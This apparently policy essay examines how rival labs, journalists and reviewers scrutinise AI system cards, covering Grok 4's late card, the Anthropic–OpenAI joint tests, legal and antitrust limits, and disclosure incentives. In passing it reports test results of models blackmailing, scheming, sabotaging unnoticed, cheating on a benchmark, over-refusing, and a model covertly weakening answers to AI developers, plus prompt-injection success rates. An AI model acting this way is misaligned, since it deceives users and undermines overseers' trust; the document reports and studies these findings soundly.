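Rival labs already have the staff, computers and tests needed to check a system card, so they can probably do it more cheaply than anyone else outside the company that wrote it. In the payoff test, p is high and c is low. Yet rivals seldom criticise each other's cards in public.

### What a competitor notices

Labs borrow each other's tests. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) measures sycophancy partly with a test from Anthropic and persuasion with one from OpenAI. xAI also audited the model's behaviour with a tool built on Petri, Anthropic's auditing software. The people who wrote those tests know their weaknesses and can recognise an implausible score.

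xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time on AgentDojo, a test of whether hidden instructions can hijack a model. The Grok 4.20 card reported 33%, an increase that would interest anyone who uses the test. xAI printed the older model's scores beside the new ones in the card's other tables but not in the AgentDojo table, and wrote that its safety training could "greatly improve" robustness.

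The gap may have an innocent explanation, since the 2% came from a version of Grok 4 with protective standing instructions, and xAI may have changed the test. Anyone who compares the two cards can see the gap, but a lab that already runs AgentDojo could test the new model with and without such instructions to find out how much of the gap they explain.

### Why rivals usually keep quiet

A lab that exposes a fault in a competitor's card can expect the competitor to check the lab's next card just as carefully. It could also lose access to the competitor's models. SQ Magazine reports that Anthropic restricted OpenAI's access to Claude in 2025 over violations of its terms of service. Nothing suggests that Anthropic was punishing criticism, but a lab that needs a rival's permission to run tests has to consider that the rival could withdraw it in response to criticism.

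Labs also share an interest in light regulation, because a scandal at one can bring new rules for all of them. But labs sometimes support stricter rules. A California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 listed Anthropic among the bill's supporters, while several technology trade groups opposed it. OpenAI lobbied against the bill in 2025 and then asked California for a stricter version in August 2026, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

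Researchers move between these companies, so one who criticises a rival's work may be criticising a former colleague or future employer. Some may also have promised not to criticise a company they left. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) notes that OpenAI published its full whistleblowing policy only after the press had revealed "highly restrictive non-disparagement clauses".

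Lawyers also have reasons to advise labs against publicly criticising their rivals. A company that makes a false claim about a competitor's product can be sued, and the court may order it to hand over emails about why it made the claim. Labs also face the free-rider problem, because if one lab pays to prove that another's benchmark score is inflated, the disappointed customers may go to a third.

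### Grok 4, July 2025

xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, without a system card. In the same week an earlier version of Grok had praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", for which xAI apologised.

Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called xAI's conduct "completely irresponsible" (Al-Sibai, *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible" Grok Scandal*). He wrote that he had been reluctant to comment because he worked for a competitor, "but it's not about competition". He complained that xAI had published nothing about dangerous-capability tests, that Grok gave advice on chemical weapons and suicide methods, and that its "companion mode" amplified emotional dependency.

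Samuel Marks of Anthropic called xAI's release "reckless". He conceded that Google and OpenAI had problems with their safety reporting, but said they at least tested their models before release and documented the results, whereas xAI did not.

Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had run dangerous-capability tests, but he gave no results. According to *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025), xAI didn't answer questions about whether a card existed. The company had never signed the 2023 White House promises, but at the Seoul summit it had agreed to disclose its models' capabilities and be open about its risk assessments. So Marks had good reason to criticise the missing document, though he couldn't have known from outside whether xAI had done any testing.

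xAI published its first model card on August 20, about six weeks after the launch. The card runs to seven pages before the references. Grok 4 scored 60% on the text questions of a virology troubleshooting test on which human experts average 22%, and xAI named expert-level biology as its area of highest concern. It said it had installed filters against biological and chemical misuse, and that the model answered at most 1% of harmful requests in its own test set. These figures support the critics' case for publishing at launch, because customers had been using the model for six weeks without knowing them.

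In *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, the blogger ailabwatch tested the card's claims. About a week after xAI published them, Grok 4 still answered a plain request for instructions on making the nerve agent sarin, though it later stopped. ailabwatch suggests that xAI's test set may have contained mainly requests that openly stated a wish to do harm, which are the easiest to refuse. Grok 4's answer shows that the safeguards were weaker than a reader would have assumed, although one request doesn't disprove a 1% average.

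ailabwatch also noticed that xAI had edited the card a day or two after publishing it, without changing the date on the front. The first version named the UK's AI Security Institute as an outside tester. It also contained a paragraph reporting the institute's finding that Grok 4 without safeguards posed "a plausible risk" of helping a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon, much like other leading models. xAI deleted the paragraph and the institute's name, but kept a reassuring sentence about what "third-party testing" had found on hacking. Nobody has explained the change, and the institute itself may have asked for it.

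Barak and Marks's criticism may well have led xAI to publish the card sooner, but xAI was also under other pressure and might have published by the autumn anyway. It had not published a card for earlier versions of Grok, so something probably changed that summer. A group of US lawmakers had asked xAI about its pre-release testing and wanted answers by August 11, according to the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) from Senator Hickenlooper's office. The EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, and xAI mentions its EU customers in the card. xAI had also missed its own May deadline for a safety framework, as Dataconomy's *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (2025) reports, and it published the overdue framework together with the card.

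The tweets had even less to do with xAI's later cards. xAI issued a card for Grok 4.1 in November 2025, and the following month it declared in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) that it complied with California's new law. Publishing cards didn't settle doubts about the company's priorities. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports a lawsuit by Devin Kim, an engineer who alleges that xAI dismissed him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to brief its leaders on safety. A month after that report, the Future of Life Institute gave xAI an F.

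### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own behaviour tests on each other's public models. Each relaxed some of its safety filters so that the other could finish the tests, and they exchanged results before publishing them on August 27.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests Anthropic ran on four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) and two of its own (Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4). A version of Claude played the user in more than a thousand long conversations, and another copy graded the replies, usually without being told which model had written them.

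GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worst on misuse. They gave detailed help to simulated users who wanted to plan terrorist attacks or buy nuclear material, often after one direct request, when their standing instructions encouraged such help. o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models on most tests, though it also refused more harmless requests. Every model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree, and all of them occasionally encouraged users who seemed delusional. In a modified version of the blackmail scenario, o3 used blackmail in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%.

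OpenAI (2025) tested Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. Both were good at keeping secrets in their standing instructions, and matched o3's perfect score on one test. They resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. They declined to answer difficult factual questions up to 70% of the time, which avoided many errors but made them less useful, and their accuracy was still low when they answered. Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates of scheming, while Opus 4 did worse when it reasoned before acting.

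Both companies admitted weaknesses in their tests. Anthropic had made OpenAI's models use tools through a text format designed for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6% of transcripts as a result. Claude models were better at carrying out sabotage unnoticed, but Anthropic attributed most of the difference to its own test setup. After correcting for the automated grader's mistakes in one jailbreak scenario, OpenAI found that Claude matched o3. It also warned that some of its prompts were written specifically to defeat OpenAI's models, which gave Claude an advantage.

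Both labs also acknowledged weaknesses in their own models. Anthropic was somewhat concerned about misuse and sycophancy in every model, including its own, except o3. OpenAI accepted that its models could improve in several areas, but added that it was already working on those areas and that GPT-5, released three weeks before the reports, did better.

The exercise shows that rivals can publish unwelcome findings about each other without a public dispute, and each learned something about its own tests. But neither set out to check the claims in the other's system cards. The models were already on sale, and both companies had agreed to take part, so the results don't show how a lab would treat a fault its rival wanted to hide.

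Leaders at both companies said they wanted more joint testing, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic share models for joint AI safety testing*. More than a year later, neither seems to have published a second round. Bowman and colleagues had expected joint exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because they take so much organising, and thought it more practical for labs to release their tests for anyone to use. xAI's use of Petri is one example. Researchers from Anthropic's fellowship programme and Thinking Machines Lab also compared models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI without needing an exchange between labs, using more than 300,000 scenarios that forced the models to choose between competing principles.

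### Reviews on a fixed schedule

If labs reviewed each other's cards twice a year on fixed dates, a review would no longer look like an attack. Assigning two specialists for a month, at $300,000 a year each, would cost a lab $50,000 per review, which is trivial for a company that spends billions on computing.

Two labs that reviewed each other would be tempted to go easy. A ring avoids this because no lab reviews its own reviewer. The first lab reviews the second, the second reviews the third, and so on until the fifth reviews the first. In each round, the order should be drawn at random and an independent reviewer should recheck one of the reports. If the recheck found a material error that the assigned lab had missed, the organisers would publish that too, so a lazy review would embarrass the lab that wrote it.

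The labs should start with released models and published cards, so they don't have to exchange secrets. Each reviewer could rerun five of the card's tests and list the questions it expected the developer to answer. After the joint exercise, OpenAI said that common testing software would make further rounds easier and suggested that government institutes could help provide it.

### A neutral body for challenges

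A lab that notices a serious error in March, when its next scheduled review is in July, would need somewhere to take a challenge in the meantime. American advertisers already have the National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body that the industry set up in 1971 to hear companies' complaints about competitors' national advertising. The advertiser has to show that it had a reasonable basis for its claim. The division publishes its decision, and either side can appeal. It can't fine anyone, but it can refer a company that ignores it to the FTC. A fast track for simple cases aims for a decision within 20 business days.

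In 2025 the division recommended that Microsoft change its claims about how much its Copilot assistant raised productivity, because the survey behind them had measured users' impressions. Reviewers could raise the same kind of objection to much of the evidence in system cards.

A similar body for system cards would need scientists on its panels who would have to protect several labs' secrets at once, as evaluators who work at more than one lab already do. Member companies could fund it through equal dues and agree in advance to answer challenges. Researchers like Barak could then pass evidence to their employer's representative instead of posting it under their own names, and the employer's lawyers would know the rules. The body should also accept challenges from people outside the industry, because members might choose not to challenge a bad practice they all share.

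### Is a system card advertising?

The Lanham Act, a US federal law, lets a business sue a competitor over false or misleading statements of fact in "commercial advertising or promotion". The business must show that the statement would matter to buyers and that it has lost sales or reputation, or probably will. It normally doesn't have to prove that the competitor meant to deceive. If an advertiser says that tests prove its claim, many courts let the challenger win by showing that the tests don't prove it, a rule that would suit disputes about benchmarks.

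Whether a card counts as advertising probably depends on the passage and how the company uses it. In the 1990s the publisher Gordon and Breach sued two physics societies over surveys that rated the societies' journals as better value than its own. A federal court in New York treated the published surveys as protected speech, but let the publisher pursue its claim that the societies had used them to promote their journals to librarians. The societies eventually won because the surveys weren't false. Under the court's distinction between publishing and promotion, a developer might be safe publishing a score in a technical report but not on a sales page.

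Some cards read a lot like sales pages. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) states that its primary purpose is to detail the model's capabilities. It claims that Grok gets results "in half as many steps as other frontier models", and plots Grok against named OpenAI and Anthropic products. On xAI's own test of whether a model honestly reports the work it has done, Grok scored 84%, GPT-5.5 65% and Opus 4.8 59%. A rival with evidence that these comparisons were wrong would have a plausible case.

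Claims about safety are harder to challenge, although some do matter to buyers. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra as its best-aligned system yet, and that misaligned outcomes in one internal computer-use test fell from 18.8% to 3.4%. A company that wants an AI model to operate its computers might well choose one for that reason. But few buyers choose a model because it can't help with a pathogen, so a rival would struggle to show that it had lost sales because a competitor understated that danger.

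Courts are also reluctant to decide scientific disputes. In 2013 a federal appeals court threw out a drug maker's Lanham Act claim over a journal article that favoured a competing product, because the conclusions were open to legitimate scientific debate and nobody had alleged that the data were invented. A system card's statement that "we judge the risk to be low" would probably get similar protection. The developer could also argue that it published the card to comply with state law, not to sell anything. Like consumer-protection law, the Lanham Act is therefore most useful against inflated capability scores.

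### What antitrust law allows

Labs that cooperate on safety have to avoid agreements that reduce competition. US law generally permits rivals to share testing methods, publish results and help write a voluntary standard through an open process. They can also lobby together for a law that would bind them all. An agreement to delay releases or slow training is legally much riskier, because it limits what customers can buy.

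Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 an engineering society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The US Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. In 1986 it ruled against a group of Indiana dentists who had jointly refused to send X-rays to insurers, supposedly to protect patients. Labs that agree to leave certain results out of their cards could be treated like the dentists.

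These limits leave room for most of the scrutiny described here. Reciprocal reviews would be fairly safe if they covered released models, the labs published the results, and nobody discussed prices or launch dates. The labs could ask the Justice Department for its view of a plan before starting. An agreed slowdown would be safer if Congress exempted it or a regulator imposed it. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that governments should not let the companies "form a safety cartel".

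### When safety criticism is a commercial weapon

A lab can use safety concerns to damage a competitor or to persuade the government to do so. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have warned US policymakers about Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. These models are cheaper, and in September 2026 Mozilla estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind the leading closed American ones. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI policy at King's College London, found the timing of calls to slow down "very suspicious", though she also thinks the companies are truly worried. The warnings are partly justified, because people can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model.

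OpenAI's request for a stricter SB 53 raises the same doubt. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the protections might be necessary but that the extra costs could become a "moat" against smaller developers. OpenAI had used a similar argument a year earlier, when it wanted fewer state rules.

Makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring took this much further in a case that reached the US Supreme Court in 1988. They wanted to keep plastic pipes out of an influential American fire-safety code, arguing that burning plastic gives off toxic fumes. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote at its annual meeting. Members rejected the plastic pipes by 394 votes to 390. The Court held that the steel companies could be liable under antitrust law because people with a financial interest had packed the vote. The result therefore couldn't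 show whether the fumes were a real hazard.

To guard against such abuse, critics at rival labs should disclose their interests, as other reviewers should. Barak did so in one sentence, but critics should also say whether they hold shares in their employer and whether the company helped prepare the criticism.

A critic should publish enough detail for someone else to reproduce the result, including the prompts, settings, model version and number of runs, with dangerous details removed. They should also run the same test on their own company's model. Otherwise, even accurate numbers can be misleading. In the Grok 4.5 card, for example, Opus 4.8 scored 0.0% on a hacking test only because it refused every task, as xAI explains in a footnote.

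The developer also needs a chance to reply before publication. Five business days would be enough for most claims, but a flaw that attackers could exploit would need longer. The reply should appear next to the criticism, but the developer should not be able to veto publication. Anthropic and OpenAI did something similar when they exchanged results.

If the two sides still disagree, the neutral body could rerun the disputed test and publish a ruling. The body's members should have no stake in either company. A developer that lost would have to correct its card, and a critic that lost would have to publish the ruling as prominently as its original accusation.

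## How criticism changes disclosure, and how it can backfire

Criticism of a system card is most likely to lead to change if it arrives before a decision is final, points to a claim that others can check, reaches someone with power over the developer, and calls for an answer on the record. In June 2026, a dispute over one passage in the card for Claude Fable 5 met all four conditions, and Anthropic changed the model's safeguards and the card within two days. But the critics knew about the problem only because Anthropic had disclosed it, so another developer might conclude that publishing less is safer.

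### From one passage to a changed card

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. Page 13 of its system card disclosed that the model would give deliberately weaker answers to people who seemed to be building advanced language models, without telling them, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Anthropic (2026) was worried about speeding up other developers whose models might pose similar risks with weaker safeguards.

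Critics could make their case by quoting Anthropic's own words, without running an experiment. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) credits another reader, Jonathon Ready, with highlighting the passage. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the objections began within hours of the release and came from researchers who build open models, safety experts who usually side with Anthropic, and former employees.

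Many of these people use Anthropic's models or advise others who do, and the company had confidentially filed to sell shares just over a week earlier, so it had customers and future investors to consider. It could also still reverse its decision, because it could change how a filter responded without withdrawing the model. When reporters asked about it, the company said it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

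Anthropic recorded the change in the card's changelog on June 11, without mentioning the critics. The filter now passes such requests to an older Opus model, and the consumer apps notify the user when this happens. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) expresses disappointment that Anthropic kept the restriction itself.

Anthropic gave up little with this concession, because it had estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It would have resisted a demand to take Fable 5 off the market much more strongly, however well that demand met the four conditions. The critics were also objecting to a policy that the card described accurately. It is probably harder to get a developer to admit that a safety conclusion is wrong.

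### Gemini 2.5 Pro's late card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, without a card. Within days, Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* pointed out that the company had promised the White House a report on every significant new model more powerful than the industry frontier. Google had called the model state of the art. It had not responded to Transformer's request for comment when the article was published.

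On April 2, Google told Fortune that a safety report on its latest AI model was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). A day later, a senior product manager gave TechCrunch a different explanation, saying that the release was "experimental" and that a card would follow when the model was ready for production. But TIME reports that Google had made the model available to all of its hundreds of millions of free users days earlier.

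The card appeared 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety tests. One governance expert called it "meager". On April 28 Google added a 17-page document with specific results. It mentioned outside testers but didn't name them.

The press criticism came too late to affect the release, but Google was still deciding when to publish the card and how much to disclose. Anyone could check that the card was missing, although people disagreed about whether Google's promise had set a deadline. Google had said on April 2 that a report was coming, so it would probably have published something anyway. The criticism may have led Google to publish the fuller document sooner, but no public evidence proves it.

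In August 2025 the activist group PauseAI UK published *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), an open letter from 60 British legislators. It called on Google DeepMind to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, to publish a timetable for future safety reports, and to name each model's outside testers and say when they tested it. These demands were specific enough for anyone to check later whether Google had met them.

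The signatories had less power than their number suggests. Of the 63 people now listed, 14 are among the 650 members of the House of Commons. The others sit in the House of Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The British government had also reportedly delayed its plans to regulate AI, so Google faced no immediate penalty for ignoring the signatories.

Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) quotes the company as saying that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested Gemini 2.5. Google also named three other testers to TIME, including Apollo Research, and said that the institute had received the model only after its release. In the spring, Google had not answered journalists' questions about government testing. The letter therefore led Google to disclose a useful fact, but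 five months too late to affect the launch.

Google's later practice was better. In May 2025, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) said that a detailed technical report would have to wait until the 2.5 models were generally available. In November, Google launched Gemini 3 Pro, which Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* also describes as a preview. That same month, without waiting for general availability, it published Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The card says it includes more essential information than earlier cards.

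That comes close to meeting the first demand in practice. Google did not meet the third demand. Mowshowitz complained that it still hadn't named the outside testers. The letter may have contributed to the improvement, but the EU's rules had taken effect in August and California had passed SB 53 in September. Either could have led to the same improvement without the letter.

### GPT-4.1 and the word "frontier"

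OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on April 14, 2025, also without a card, and publicly answered critics within a day. TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) reports that a spokesperson said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and wouldn't get a card.

OpenAI had a reasonable argument for releasing GPT-4.1 without a system card. The White House promise covered only models more powerful than the current frontier, and OpenAI said its reasoning models, such as o3, beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. But a model can be behind the frontier and still be less safe than the one it replaces. SplxAI, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, ran more than 1,000 simulated cases with GPT-4.1 as a financial adviser. CyberScoop reports that SplxAI concluded the model was three times more likely than GPT-4o to go off topic and allow deliberate misuse. SplxAI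 had reused instructions from its tests of the older model, which may have put GPT-4.1 at a disadvantage. A card could have helped readers judge how much of the difference was real.

A month after the launch, OpenAI opened a Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page of test results for several models, including GPT-4.1. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* presents this as a response to claims that the company wasn't taking safety seriously, while OpenAI called it part of an effort to communicate more proactively. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying the page showed only "a subset" of its results. Readers could check how often the model hallucinated, but they couldn't learn from the scores alone why OpenAI thought it was safe to release.

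In May OpenAI also brought GPT-4.1 to paying ChatGPT subscribers, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*. This gave critics a second chance to press for a system card, because the company had to decide again what to publish, now for a much larger group of users, but it still didn't issue one.

| Criticism | Was a decision open? | Could others check it? | Who had power over the developer? | Answer on the record | What followed |
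|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5's hidden filter | Yes | Yes, from the card | Customers and future investors | Apology | New filter behaviour and revised card |
| Press on Gemini 2.5 Pro | On the card, not the release | Yes | Nobody directly | "Forthcoming" | A short card, then a fuller document |
| Legislators on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Only for later models | Yes | Parliament, in theory | Denial, with some testers named | Faster reporting for Gemini 3 Pro, perhaps for other reasons |
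| Press and researchers on GPT-4.1 | Yes | The absence, but not whether OpenAI owed a card | Nobody directly | Refusal | Some test scores, no card |

Four episodes are too few to show that every condition is necessary, but they suggest that critics can get a developer to respond more easily than they can get it to change. OpenAI also answered the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex without conceding it. When a developer's promise lets it decide what counts as "frontier", critics need someone else who can settle the question. SB 53's computing threshold at least gives both sides the same test.

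### Corrections that credit an outsider

Developers correct their cards but rarely say that a critic prompted the correction. In the changelog for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered the model's best single-agent score on BrowseComp, a test of finding information online, from 83.97% to 83.73%. An improved cheating detector had found three more answers that the model had reached in unintended ways. Anthropic lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 74.72% to 74.01% for the same reason. Anthropic deserves credit for lowering its own scores, but the changes are small and neither entry names an outside critic.

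The evidence of influence is stronger for reviewers with private access. In its 2025 pilot sabotage report, Anthropic acknowledged that METR's questions had exposed miscommunication among its staff about whether training might have made the models' written reasoning less likely to reveal harmful aims. Anthropic added that working with METR had sped up some changes in its practices.

METR also reviewed two versions of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6: the one dated February 11, 2026, and a revision it received on March 3. METR told readers that it expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the revision's content, and promised a new review if the update contained other changes that materially affected its opinions. Anthropic could still have published something different, but readers would have known what METR expected and could have questioned the discrepancy.

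METR used the same method for the report that relied on a survey of 16 employees. It reviewed the original and published an *Updated Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section* (2026), which took into account the changes METR expected Anthropic to make. In the updated review, METR had no issues with how Anthropic presented the available evidence, though it still recommended a larger survey with more detailed response options. Someone should compare the final report with both reviews to check whether Anthropic made the expected changes.

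Public critics rarely get credit for changing a system card, partly because they see it only after publication, when the developer would have to admit a mistake in public. A developer may also have found the error itself, or its lawyers may have advised against thanking the person who reported it. But without credit, reviewers can't show donors that their work changes anything.

*Blueprints of Trust* (2025) proposes a version history for system cards that lists the date and type of each change, the hazard it concerns and the parts of the system affected. Developers could add a line naming whoever reported the problem, with that person's consent, or saying "Found internally". After a year, readers could see from the entries how much outsiders had contributed.

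### When silence is cheaper

Suppose a developer discovers a flaw in its model and has to decide whether to disclose it in the system card. If it does, criticism will do it 10 units of harm, in invented units that cover lost sales, staff time and embarrassment. If it stays silent, suspicion from a few readers will do it 2 units of harm, and there is a 10% chance that the flaw will come out and bring a penalty of 50 more. The expected harm from silence is 2 + 0.1 × 50, or 7 units, so a developer that cares only about this harm will say nothing.

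If readers become more suspicious of gaps, so that suspicion costs 6 instead of 2, silence costs 6 + 5, or 11, and the developer will disclose. In general, disclosure is cheaper if

d < s + f × k

Here d is the harm to the lab from criticism after disclosure, s is the harm from suspicion, f is the chance that the flaw comes out and leads to a penalty, and k is the size of the penalty. If the other figures keep their original values, disclosure becomes less harmful to the lab than silence when s rises above 5, f rises above 16%, k rises above 80 or d falls below 7.

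More scrutiny can therefore backfire if it falls mainly on the flaws developers admit. If reviewers criticise published flaws twice as harshly and d rises to 20, but nobody looks harder for hidden ones, developers have more reason to stay silent. The scrutiny then harms the most candid developer most, and a rival that publishes nothing gains an advantage.

Developers can also mention the flaw so vaguely that few readers understand it. Suppose criticism of the vague sentence causes a loss of 3, and the chance of the penalty is 2% because the developer can later point to the sentence in its defence. The expected loss is then 4, which is less than for either full disclosure or silence. It remains the lowest of the three even after the loss from suspicion of silence rises to 6.

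A developer can also choose not to run the test. It then has no result to hide and, unless a law requires the test, little risk of a penalty for concealment. It faces only suspicion, which harms it less than full disclosure in both examples. Public pressure to reveal bad results could therefore lead developers to run fewer tests.

The same reasoning applies to internal records. An email warning of a flaw may help colleagues fix it, but it may also help someone suing the company prove that it knew about the flaw. Staff then learn to raise concerns in meetings instead of in writing. In 2024 a US judge who ruled against Google in an antitrust case criticised how far the company had gone to avoid leaving a paper trail. For years, Google had deleted many employee chats after 24 hours by default. The case was not about AI safety, but a safety reviewer with access to such a company would find the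 same gaps.

In February 2023, users found that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes became aggressive and even threatened them. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what caused them. The paper argues that such a report would have helped other researchers but wasn't in Microsoft's public-relations interest.

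The Fable 5 dispute could have taught Anthropic the same lesson. If Anthropic had left out the passage on page 13, its critics would have had nothing to quote. But users might have discovered the hidden filter themselves, which would have been a bigger scandal. Goldman notes that earlier in 2026 developers had complained when Anthropic quietly changed Claude Code and, they said, made it worse. Anthropic has kept publishing long cards, so the dispute doesn't seem to have put it off disclosure altogether, though outsiders can't tell whether it now leaves out some awkward passages.

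### Why readers don't treat silence as bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each explained why sellers might disclose even unflattering facts when no law requires it. Suppose every model has a risk score between 0 and 100, spread evenly, and each developer can prove its own score at no cost. If nobody discloses, buyers assume the average, 50, so every developer with a score below 50 gains by proving it. Buyers then know that the remaining developers average 75, so those with scores between 50 and 75 disclose too. The next average is 87.5, and the process continues until every developer except the riskiest has had a reason to disclose.

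If this worked for system cards, outsiders could rely on suspicion alone. It depends on several assumptions that mostly don't hold:

- Developers must be able to prove what they disclose. Chaudhury found that readers could directly verify only 21% of a sample of claims, so a reassuring statement doesn't separate a safe model from a dangerous one very well.
- Readers must know that the developer has the information. A missing sabotage result may mean that the model failed the test, or that nobody ran it.
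- Disclosure must be free. In practice, details can help attackers and competitors, so a developer with good results may also keep quiet.
- Readers must notice the gap and be able to act on it. Few people know which tests ought to appear in a 300-page document, and customers have little to lose from a biological risk that falls mainly on strangers.

Even in simpler markets, people don't seem suspicious enough. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012) studied films that American studios had declined to show to critics before release. Audiences should have guessed that these films were bad, but the films earned about 10% to 30% more than similar ones that critics had seen in advance.

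Mathios (2000) provides some evidence of what a legal requirement adds, using supermarket sales of salad dressing before and after the United States made nutrition labels compulsory. Low-fat dressings already had labels, but many fattier ones did not. Once labels were required, the fattiest dressings lost sales. This suggests that shoppers had not already been treating a missing label as a warning, since otherwise the new labels should have made little difference.

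### Making candour the cheaper choice

Critics can start by treating a missing card as worse than a poor one. A public list of new models without cards, showing how many days overdue each card is, would take very little work to maintain. Rating organisations could score a missing test lower than a bad result that the developer reported honestly.

When a developer admits a problem, critics should ask its rivals about the same problem. After the Fable 5 dispute, for example, reporters could have asked OpenAI, Google and xAI whether any of their models weakened answers without telling the user. A refusal to reply would also have been news. PauseAI UK's director told TIME that the group had chosen Google partly because DeepMind is based in London, and that it was also worried about other companies. Location is a sensible reason for British campaigners to start with Google. But Nolan considered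 Meta's card for Llama 4 about as brief as Google's, and xAI had released Grok 4 in July without a card. A letter to all three companies would have made it harder for Google to conclude that it was being singled out for its location.

To credit candour, critics mostly need to judge the disclosure separately from the conduct. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz quotes the policy researcher Peter Wildeford, who thought it good that Anthropic worked with outside testers, bad that they had too little time for meaningful tests, and good that Anthropic had disclosed this. But disclosing a problem shouldn't protect a developer from criticism of it. The hidden filter deserved criticism even though Anthropic had admitted to it. If admitting something excused it, developers could excuse anything by putting it in their cards.

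These two habits could change the decision in the invented example. Suppose credit for candour reduces the harm that disclosure does to the developer from 10 to 7, and comparisons with rivals increase the harm from suspicion from 2 to 4. The total harm from silence is then 9, so the developer discloses rather than staying silent, even though the penalty hasn't changed. But writing a vague sentence or not running the test would still do less harm to the developer, at 4 each.

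A law or an industry standard could set minimum contents for system cards, requiring every developer to run certain tests and to report the number of runs, the failures and any escape from a test environment. Skipping a test or reporting the results vaguely would then break the rule. Developers would also be less afraid of going first, because their competitors would have to publish the same facts. But companies may treat the minimum as a maximum, so critics should go on praising those that publish more.

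The last remedy is to protect honest corrections. American aviation has done something similar since the 1970s. Pilots who report their own mistakes to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator if the violation was unintentional and they report it within ten days. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA removes the names and publishes lessons from the reports.

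For system cards, a state could waive the fine for a false statement if the developer corrected it within ten business days of discovering the error and explained what had changed. The waiver should not apply if the developer knew the statement was false when publishing it, or if someone had already filed a complaint. It should also require a dated entry in the changelog, so that a developer couldn't qualify with a silent edit like the one xAI made to its Grok 4 card.

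US federal rules stop plaintiffs from using a repair made after an accident to prove that the defendant was negligent, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make repairs. A legislature could apply the same rule to corrections of system cards. Plaintiffs could still use the original statement and the company's internal records as evidence of the mistake.

### Measuring whether scrutiny works

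A government or foundation that pays for scrutiny will want to know whether it works. Four measures are fairly easy to collect, but developers and reviewers can manipulate all of them.

| Measure | How someone could game it | A partial safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Share of claims that outsiders can check | The developer adds trivial claims that are easy to verify, or drops difficult ones | Sample claims from a fixed list of safety topics and count a missing topic as a failure |
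| Days from a card's publication to its first review | A reviewer posts a superficial summary, perhaps written by AI, on the first day | Count only reviews that list the claims they checked |
| Share of criticisms answered within 30 days | The developer sends a stock reply, or a critic splits one complaint into ten | Have an independent person group the complaints and judge whether each reply addresses the point |
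| Share of confirmed material errors corrected | The developer disputes every error, or makes many cosmetic edits | Let a neutral panel decide what is material and ignore the number of edits |

The number of edits is an especially misleading guide to their importance. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic — Claude Sonnet 5 System Card* (2026), an entry from a website that tracks changes to company policies, recorded 251 modified sentences in a July update. Many of the changes concerned spacing, punctuation and page numbers, and the tracker rated the update as low severity. The Opus 4.6 changelog, by contrast, records a one-word addition to Anthropic's account of an earlier promise to write sabotage risk reports. The account had said the promise covered "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5, and Anthropic changed this to "all future frontier models". Anthropic said it was restoring the original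 wording, but the added word could exempt some models from the promise.

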